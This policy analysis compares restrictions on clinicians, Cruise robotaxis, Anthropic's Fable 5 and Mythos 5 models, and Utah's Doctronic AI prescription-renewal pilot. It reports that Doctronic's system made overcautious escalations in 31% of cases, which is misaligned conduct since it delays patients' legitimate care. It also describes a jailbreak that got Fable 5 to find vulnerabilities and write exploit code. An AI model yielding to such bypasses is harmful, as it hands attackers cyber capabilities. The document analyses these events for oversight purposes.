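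Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (*National hospital mortality surveillance system*, 2018) counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016 and examined the regulator's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator had pursued 154 of these. In 69% of those, the trusts' own reviews found care that could be improved, and in 25% the trusts thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes.

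The 69% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study had no comparison group of trusts without an alert. Reviewers typically read the notes of 24 patients, and a careful reader could probably find something to improve in that many notes from any hospital. The 25% is stronger evidence, but it comes from trusts judging themselves, and they had reasons to play down any harm. Repeat alerts also led to findings of poor care less often than single ones (52% against 75%), though one would expect the reverse if each alert strengthened the case against a hospital.

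Chance accounts for some of the alerts. The programme sets its limit so that each chart has a 0.1% probability of a false alarm over 12 months. With 154 trusts and 122 charts for each, that could produce about 19 false alarms a year, roughly a fifth of the 90 or so alerts the programme generated. At a 1% limit, there could be almost 190 false alarms.

Half of the investigated alerts involved errors in how staff had coded diagnoses, but hospitals can also use bad data as an excuse. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English Midlands, set off a series of alerts from mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed its coding. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients.

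The follow-up was slow. A median of 15 weeks passed between a chart crossing its limit and the letter to the trust, and the regulator's case then stayed open for a median of another 23 weeks. Even if a statistical test could detect a problem in an afternoon, people would still have to establish the cause.

### The case against Lucia de Berk

De Berk was a children's nurse in the Netherlands. Her colleagues gossiped about her difficult childhood and striking personality, and she had been under suspicion for months when a child in her care suddenly died. The hospital immediately announced that the death was completely unexpected. Officials then looked back through her shifts and identified eight more deaths or resuscitations as suspicious, and investigators added others from two hospitals where she had worked before. Police arrested her in 2001, according to Gill, Fenton and Lagnado's *Statistical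 issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021). A court convicted her of four murders in 2003, and an appeal court raised the number to seven in 2004.

At Lucia de Berk's trial, a criminologist testified that the chance of so many deaths on her shifts was 1 in 342 million. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report commissioned by the Royal Statistical Society, explains that he had calculated a p-value for each of the three hospitals and multiplied them together. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work.

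Multiplying p-values from different hospitals can make almost any nurse look guilty, because p-values are never greater than 1 and the product shrinks with every hospital added. A nurse with an average p-value of 0.5 at each of 20 hospitals would get a product of about one in a million. The correct calculation gives the probability that chance alone would produce a product as small as the one observed. For three independent p-values with product *x*, that probability is *x*(1 − ln *x* + (ln *x*)²/2). For the figure from the trial, this gives about 1 in 1.6 million, so the multiplication alone had exaggerated the coincidence more than 200 times.

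The rest of the error came from an unrealistic model and biased data. Once statisticians had allowed for these as well, the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. At that rate, about four in every 100 nurses would have a record as bad as hers by chance.

The deaths on de Berk's shifts had several possible innocent explanations. She was an excellent nurse who had quickly been given harder work, and her ward had begun to receive babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care. A conscientious nurse also checks her patients more often, so she is more likely to discover a death during her own shift than to leave it for the next. When the judges asked de Berk whether her workload or night shifts might explain the deaths, she could offer nothing to help her case because she had neither the records nor the expertise to answer. Most clinicians under review would be in the same position.

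Besides the statistics, the prosecution of Lucia de Berk had toxicology results for two patients, which Green and colleagues consider weak, and a diary entry about "a very great secret". Further medical evidence emerged after her conviction, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

### How investigators count selectively

Most murder investigations begin with a clear murder. The statistician Richard Gill points out in Leiden University's *In a normal murder case, you actually have a body* (2023) that investigators looking at a cluster of hospital deaths may instead assume there is a murderer and then favour the evidence that fits. In de Berk's case, officials already had a suspect when they were deciding which deaths were suspicious.

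Green and colleagues give an invented example of how much knowing about a suspect can bias reviewers. A ward treats 1,000 patients a year, and its deaths double from 100 to 200 because the patients are sicker or the staff are overstretched. A new nurse, who has done nothing wrong, arrived just before the increase. Unbiased reviewers would call 10% of the deaths suspicious in both years. Reviewers who know about the nurse would call 15% of the deaths suspicious after she arrived and 5% before.

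| | All deaths | Suspicious, according to fair reviewers | Suspicious, according to biased reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the nurse arrived | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Year after | 200 | 20 | 30 |
| Increase | Double | Double | Six times |

Even the fair reviewers' figures are misleading, because the nurse did not cause the doubling. The bias then triples the apparent effect, although the reviewers changed their judgment of only one death in twenty.

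Experts do seem open to this kind of influence. Green and colleagues cite an experiment in which forensic pathologists read the same autopsy findings with different background details. They were more likely to call a child's death a homicide if the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and with a grandmother. Other pathologists replied that who was looking after a child is legitimate evidence. That may be true for a death certificate, but it causes trouble in an investigation like de Berk's. If reviewers call a death suspicious because de Berk was on duty, and a court then treats that suspicious death as evidence against her, her presence has been counted twice.

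Green and colleagues recommend that specialists classify each death without knowing whether the suspect had access to the patient. A hospital reviewing the surgeon whose patient had a bile duct injury could similarly remove her name from the charts and mix them with her colleagues'. Lawrence Poliner's hospital did part of this when it eventually had an outside reviewer assess other cardiologists' cases alongside his. The clinic could easily do the same for the billing agent by shuffling its refunds with those issued by employees and asking a reviewer to judge them all.

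### Unlikely patterns and false alarms

A p-value is the probability of a pattern of deaths at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming only chance was at work. Even when calculated correctly, it isn't the probability that someone is innocent. Treating a p-value of one in a million as a one-in-a-million chance of innocence is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Green and colleagues compare it to confusing the chance that a dog has four legs with the chance that a four-legged animal is a dog.

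An unlikely pattern may also have a cause that is neither luck nor the suspect. Jane Bolding, a nurse in Maryland, was the main nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist put the odds of this happening by chance at one in 100 trillion. In 1988 a judge acquitted her because the figures showed only that she was present. Luck is a poor explanation for a difference that large, but it isn't the only innocent one. In Toronto, a nurse came under suspicion after a cluster of baby deaths that may have been caused by new artificial latex in feeding tubes and bottles. On an English ward, the rise in deaths began on the day the hospital changed its supplier of milk formula.

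As with screening by five charts, the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how many clinicians are dangerous. Suppose a hospital system runs the sequential test, with 1% error rates, on 1,000 clinicians, 5 of whom are dangerous. The test will flag all or nearly all of the 5, along with about 10 of the other 995. About two-thirds of the flagged clinicians will therefore be innocent, even though the test is right 99% of the time.

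Bayes' rule gives the same answer for one clinician. The odds that she is dangerous after the alarm equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more likely an alarm is if she is dangerous:

5/995 × 0.99/0.01 ≈ 0.5, or 1 to 2.

If 50 of the 1,000 were dangerous instead of 5, about 84% of the alarms would be correct, even though the test would be no better. Murder is much rarer. Green and colleagues put the prior chance that a given clinician is killing patients at around one in millions, so even if a cluster of deaths were a million times more likely under murder than under coincidence, coincidence might still be the better explanation.

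Fifteen flagged clinicians are few enough to investigate individually. Suspending all of them would stop ten competent people from working, and the suspensions would become harder to justify the longer they lasted. Requiring a colleague's approval for each operation would protect patients while letting the ten keep working, if enough colleagues were available.

New evidence can separate the two groups quickly. A second test with the same error rates, if independent of the first, would clear almost all of the ten and still flag nearly all of the five. Waiting for another 610 operations would take too long, so the second test would usually have to use a different kind of evidence, such as a blind review of the charts. In Shipman's case, that evidence was the altered records and the forged will. Finding nothing is also informative, because investigators would expect a clinician who was deliberately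 harming patients to leave some trace besides the deaths.

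## Cruise robotaxis and two Anthropic models: regulators restrict an AI system

In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to halve its driverless fleet in San Francisco while the agency investigated two crashes. About two months later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, which withdrew both worldwide the same evening. In all three cases, officials acted before anyone had settled how dangerous the system was, and much of their evidence came from private companies.

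### Halving the fleet

The DMV made its request after a collision at about 10 p.m. on a Thursday. KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reports that an emergency vehicle answering a call hit a driverless Cruise car that had entered an intersection on a green light. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet "until the investigation is complete and Cruise takes appropriate corrective actions", according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

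Cruise could have refused, but Mission Local reports that the DMV reserved the right to suspend or revoke the company's permits if it saw a risk to public safety. Lawrence Poliner faced a similar choice when his department chair asked him to accept an abeyance.

The agreement limited only the number of cars. Each car still on the road ran the same software and could do everything it had done the day before, so the cut reduced the public's exposure to any fault but did not make individual trips safer.

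An invented example shows how much that helps. Suppose Cruise ran as many cars as the limits allowed, with 12 hours of day and 12 of night. The halved fleet would drive 2,400 hours a day, compared with 4,800 before. If a fault causes harm once in every *m* hours of driving on average, the chance of at least one harmful event in *h* hours is 1 − e^(−*h*/*m*). Over the 45 days or so between the request and the collision on 2 October, the results would be:

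| Average driving time between harmful events | Chance of at least one with the full fleet | Chance with half the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 88% | 66% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 19% | 10% |

The cut halves the expected number of injuries in both rows, but if the fault is fairly common, someone will probably still get hurt. A fault that nobody has noticed yet also takes twice as long to appear in the smaller fleet.

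Cruise worked on the problem that had prompted the request, though a different fault mattered in October. Government Fleet's *California DMV Removes Cruise's Driverless Vehicle Testing Permits* (2023) reports that the company updated its software so that cars slowed when they detected a siren and better predicted what emergency vehicles would do.

### The collision of 2 October

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph. The DMV concluded that this second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some.

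Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a minor crash. Cruise said in a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International that its collision detection subsystem could make a car do this when it should have stayed where it was. The federal recall record, *Cruise Llc*, lists 950 potentially affected vehicles. Any of them might have done the same thing in the same situation. The August limit made that situation less frequent but did not change how a car would respond to it.

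A lower speed limit would probably not have helped either, because the car dragged her at 7 mph. A safety driver might have helped a great deal by keeping the car still after the first stop, much as Mark Hoyle physically stopped one of Christopher Duntsch's operations.

### The missing footage

Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

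Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), another regulator of robotaxis, gave a different account. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October. Those who briefed regulators meant to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let the "video speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly and in full. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV.

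Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the firm had not finished reviewing documents and that some staff were unavailable, partly because of layoffs after the suspension. The firm's findings are most persuasive where they go against Cruise, its client. Fortune (2024) quotes the firm's criticism of Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators, and the firm agreed with the DMV that Cruise had not verbally described the dragging.

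It is harder to say whether Cruise meant to hide the dragging. It showed the full video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments on 3 October and discussed the dragging with them, which is evidence against a cover-up. But its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. Cruise said publicly that it had shared "the full video" with regulators including the DMV shortly after the incident, but the DMV says it received its copy 11 days after the collision.

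The shortened video was arguably worse than no video, because it showed a car braking hard for a woman whom someone else had knocked into its path. An official who saw only that might have concluded that the car had performed well. Cruise owned the cameras and the driving data, and the DMV discovered the omission only because another agency knew more. A hospital reviewer who relies on a surgeon's operative note has the same problem, though a nurse or an anaesthetist can usually say what else happened in the room.

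The delay also left driverless cars on the road for longer. The DMV suspended Cruise 11 days after receiving the full footage. If it had seen the footage on 3 October and taken just as long to decide, it would have acted ten days sooner.

### A suspension with no end date

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and for driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds:

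- the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation;
- Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety;
- its acts or omissions made testing on public roads an unreasonable risk;
- it was engaging in a practice that required immediate suspension for public safety.

The misrepresentation made another partial limit hard to justify. The DMV would have needed to know what else could go wrong in order to choose a safe number of cars or set of streets, and Cruise had most of that information. The DMV wrote in its order that the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the vehicles "effectively and timely".

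Even so, Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. This reduced authority resembled that of a surgeon who may operate only with a proctor able to intervene. Cruise installed the software repair in its supervised test fleet first, and the recall required it to repair every affected driverless car before returning it to service.

Cruise had five days to request a hearing, and the DMV had to hold one within 21 days of the request. The suspension stayed in force in the meantime. A physician's suspension can also stay in force before a hearing if delay may put patients in imminent danger. Cruise's suspension had no set length, and to end it the company had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies.

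Cruise soon stopped its robotaxi service across the United States. On 1 December the CPUC ordered the company to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments, and Cruise offered a settlement on 5 January 2024. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also investigated, and IoT World Today reported a Justice Department inquiry. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

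### California's new powers

In August 2023 the California DMV had to ask Cruise to reduce its fleet, but since 28 April 2026 it has had explicit authority to order a reduction. When public safety requires it, the DMV may limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars operate, according to its announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

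Limits on place, speed and weather can remove dangers that halving the fleet couldn't, because they change what each car may do. If cars fail in heavy rain, keeping them all off wet roads removes the danger, and the company can still operate on dry days. But the regulator has to know that rain is the problem. In September 2023 the known problem was emergency vehicles, and a limit designed around them would not have addressed the pullover fault.

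The rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars for the duration of an incident. The company has two minutes after receiving the officials' message to direct its cars to leave. This interim restriction is very narrow and involves no accusation of wrongdoing.

To get a new permit for a commercial service, a company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply. For ordinary cars, each phase of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles. As with a surgeon's clean charts, 50,000 miles without a serious failure is limited evidence about rare events, because it would still be compatible at the 95% level with a rate of about one serious failure every 17,000 miles.

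The DMV should also depend somewhat less on what companies choose to show it. Manufacturers must report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, though they still supply those figures themselves. Since 1 July 2026, police who see an apparent traffic violation have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which provides an outside source. According to Inside Global Tech, the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond to a notice.

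### Two models withdrawn in an evening

The federal government has no comparable published rules for AI models. In October 2026, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* described a "de facto AI model licensing system" whose framework the Trump administration had still not released. The framework is officially voluntary. In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the treatment of Anthropic in June made it voluntary "in name only", because other developers had seen what could happen to them.

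On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI, which stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

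At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to have a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

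The restriction was therefore much broader in practice than the order required. Users in the United States also lost access, although the order did not cover American citizens. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Nationality was also a poor basis for the restriction, because a method of defeating Fable 5's safeguards works equally well for Americans and foreigners. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

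### The evidence from Amazon

Commerce did not specify its security concern in the letter, according to Anthropic. The trigger was a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

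David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed nothing special. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

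If those tests are right, the demonstration is almost no evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on sale, though it is still evidence that the safeguards could be bypassed. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model, a serious enough bypass could have given the public the abilities that Anthropic was reserving for trusted organisations. A useful test would try the same method on harder and more harmful tasks. Anthropic says the method did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

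The jailbreak can't explain why the government also restricted Mythos 5, whose users already worked with fewer safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Removing that partner's access would have been a much narrower response.

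Hospitals must define their triggers before they need them, and nobody had done so here. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because no formal testing or agreed threshold lay behind it. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things:

1. how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
2. how many different harmful tasks it works for;
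3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
4. how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first. The scale would be more convincing if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

### Warning, legal basis and appeal

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had any warning. Sacks said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentions no such request and says the government had provided only verbal evidence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes "a secret letter issued without warning". Both accounts could be partly true if officials made the request in an informal conversation, but Anthropic would then have had no written case to answer.

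Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor sales to particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

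Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export. But users only send prompts and receive answers, while the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on the company's servers. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, a bill that would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power.

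Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on a model's answers, so access might slowly transfer the technology. It could also reply that an individual answer might count as controlled information if it helps someone build a cyberweapon. *Harvard Law Review* finds the first reply weak, because the regulations exclude compiled software from the equivalent rule even though people can reverse-engineer it. The second reply supports restricting dangerous answers much better than it supports banning all use. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote that on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

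Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had time to settle the question. Poliner's abeyance was probably also too short for a court to have lifted it before it ended.

| | Cruise, August 2023 | Cruise, October 2023 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Half the driverless fleet | All driverless service and testing in California | Two models, worldwide |
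| What continued | Up to 50 cars by day and 150 at night | Testing with a safety driver | Anthropic's other models |
| Reasons | Public statement | Public statement and written findings | Private letter without details of the concern |
| Route to challenge it | Refuse, and risk suspension | Hearing within 21 days of a request | Talks with officials, or a lawsuit |
| Condition for return | Completed investigation and corrective action | Proof that Cruise had corrected the deficiencies | No published standard |

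### The terms of return

The government restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, which makes sense if the government trusted those users more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

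By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies to one known technique, and the next jailbreak may be quite different. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets a reply, but from a weaker model.

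This restriction was far narrower than the one it replaced. In hospital terms, the government had first suspended every privilege and then settled for removing part of one. Anthropic could hardly have trained the classifier in 90 minutes, so a narrow option may not have existed on 12 June. Anthropic could perhaps have blocked all cybersecurity requests for two weeks, but that would have relied on the type of safeguard Amazon had just bypassed.

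Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the jailbreak. It would give the government more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). It is unclear which of these promises were conditions of the return. Some of them were to continue work Anthropic was already doing.

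### What the government has not disclosed

Commerce has not published the evidence it acted on, the test it applied, or the standard Anthropic had to meet. It cited military intelligence uses without explaining which ones the models made possible. The administration finished its framework for reviewing new models in early August and kept that secret too. Conner lists basic questions that remained open in October, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

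Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them. OpenAI's experience supports part of that claim. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

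Secrecy makes it especially hard to judge the government's motives. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court for months after designating it a "supply chain risk", and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Neither fact proves that officials acted out of spite. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The Fifth Circuit could decide Poliner's case without considering motive because the hospital's reasons and much of its evidence were in the court record, but Commerce has published no such record for its 12 June decision.

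## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: authority granted in stages

In December 2025 Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic, a New York company, renew prescriptions, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). At first, a physician had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Under the company's agreement with the state, physicians would later check renewals only after the system had issued them, and eventually check only a sample. Unlike Cruise and Anthropic, which lost authority they already had, Doctronic's system starts with little authority and gains more in stages, as a surgeon new to a hospital does under a proctor.

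Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time, mainly to find out whether the rule should change. The agency that regulates the profession has to agree. In October 2025 the office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed an agreement (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is the final text despite its title). The division promised not to take enforcement action over the AI's prescription renewals for 12 months, provided Doctronic kept to the terms.

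### From approval to sampling

A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If the case looks routine, it recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it escalates the case to a physician.

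The system may renew only the drugs on a list attached to the agreement, which originally had 192 entries. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The agreement divides the physicians' checks into three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after the system has issued it.
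3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

The first phase requires approval before a prescription is renewed, and the second relies on review afterwards. Reviewing afterwards is less dangerous here than in surgery, because a physician who finds a bad renewal the next morning can still call the pharmacy or tell the patient to stop taking the pills. A cut bile duct can't be repaired by a colleague reading the operative note. Catching bad renewals this way only works if the review is quick, and the agreement sets no deadline for it.

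Published accounts of the first phase differ because the state changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must also approve the move. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, similarly gives the requirement as 250 renewals in each drug class rather than 250 patients in all.

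The change makes the first phase much more demanding. If blood thinners account for 2% of requests, the first 250 prescriptions of all kinds would include about five of them, and five clean cases are too few to rule out a very high error rate. The drug list has nine classes, so if the state's medication groups are the same, physicians would have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group had advanced. A group with one request a week would need almost five years. The state can extend a pilot to three years at most, so some groups might never leave the first phase. Hospitals have a similar problem when a surgeon performs an operation too rarely for anyone to assess her.

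Accounts of the second phase differ too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case.

### No rule for stepping down

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human. It sets no targets, so neither a 99% nor an 85% physician agreement rate would clearly meet or miss the standard. The state says in its FAQ that a missed benchmark "stops the advance". That would keep a system from gaining authority, but it would not take away authority it already had.

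If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void. Either the office or Doctronic can also end the agreement at any time for any reason. The agreement has no provision that automatically returns the system to an earlier phase.

Officials could probably arrange a step-down anyway. Doctronic must follow any other safeguards the office prescribes, and the office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing. But another clause requires both sides to sign any change to the agreement, so the company might argue that a step-down needed its consent. The system would also keep issuing renewals until officials had noticed the problem, chosen a remedy and written it down.

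They might not notice quickly. Suppose the system is in the third phase, issues 500 renewals a month and makes a serious mistake in 2% of them, or ten a month. If physicians review 5% of renewals, they read 25, and there is a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) that none of the 25 contains a serious mistake. If they review 10%, the chance is still 36%. Patients and pharmacists might report some of the mistakes sooner, and Doctronic must report any harm it learns about, but the agreement sets no separate deadline for doing so.

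### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

| Outcome | Number in every 1,000 requests |
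|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information | 65 |
| Neither physician found the renewal appropriate | About 22 |
| The system did not recommend renewal | 280 |

The 97% figure is generous because second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated. Their opinions could therefore raise the figure but not lower it. A second review of the other 655 renewals might have produced some new objections.

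Judging by the two percentages, many of the first physicians' objections probably reflected real features of the cases and not just differences in temperament. If each physician had objected to a random 9% of renewals, second physicians would have supported only 9% of the first physicians' objections, and the combined figure would have been above 99%. Second physicians actually supported about a third of the objections.

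Physicians judged 31% of the system's clinical escalations overcautious. These errors are safer than wrong approvals because the patient waits for a doctor but doesn't receive a drug she shouldn't have. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could also produce more bad approvals, and the earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about the altered system. A surgeon who starts operating with a robot needs a new focused review, but the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to restart the first phase after changing the system.

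Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer had a strong interest in a high agreement rate. Dinsmore reports that patients pay $4 for a renewal. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, $4 covers two minutes, so the business would be far more attractive once physicians stopped reading every case. A better test would have outside physicians decide each case before seeing the system's recommendation.

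Even independent reviewers would miss some errors, because they would rely on the information the system had gathered. Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes and doesn't know that her kidneys have deteriorated. Her answers are reassuring and her prescription record is normal, so the system recommends a renewal, the physician agrees, and the case counts as a success in the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a full health record may contain laboratory results, new diagnoses and hospital notes that are missing from Surescripts.

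The office replies that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information than this. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. The comparison is partly fair, but an emergency refill is meant to cover a gap, while Doctronic's patients could renew several times. The office also accepts that missing information matters most in the long-term conditions Doctronic handles.

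The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

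### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also objected to treating renewals as clerical work. A physician renewing a prescription has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still helps. Without that assessment, a patient may stay on a poor treatment for years.

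Speaking for himself, Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that officials had in effect answered, "no, you don't have a say in it". The board only advises the licensing division, so it could not order a suspension.

The state refused the next day. The heads of the two agencies replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician approved every renewal. They considered the pilot already safe and said they could modify or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

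The state's main argument was good during the first phase because the system was already behind an approval gate, which is one of the strongest restrictions short of suspension. Suspending the system would have protected patients only from mistakes that Doctronic's physicians also missed. But the board's clinical objection was largely about such mistakes, since a physician who reads the system's summary may not be reassessing the patient in the way the board meant.

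The argument also no longer applies once the second phase begins. The board could have asked for something narrower, such as keeping the pilot in its first phase until outside reviewers had checked the results. That would have directly addressed the concern about supervision while still letting patients get their renewals.

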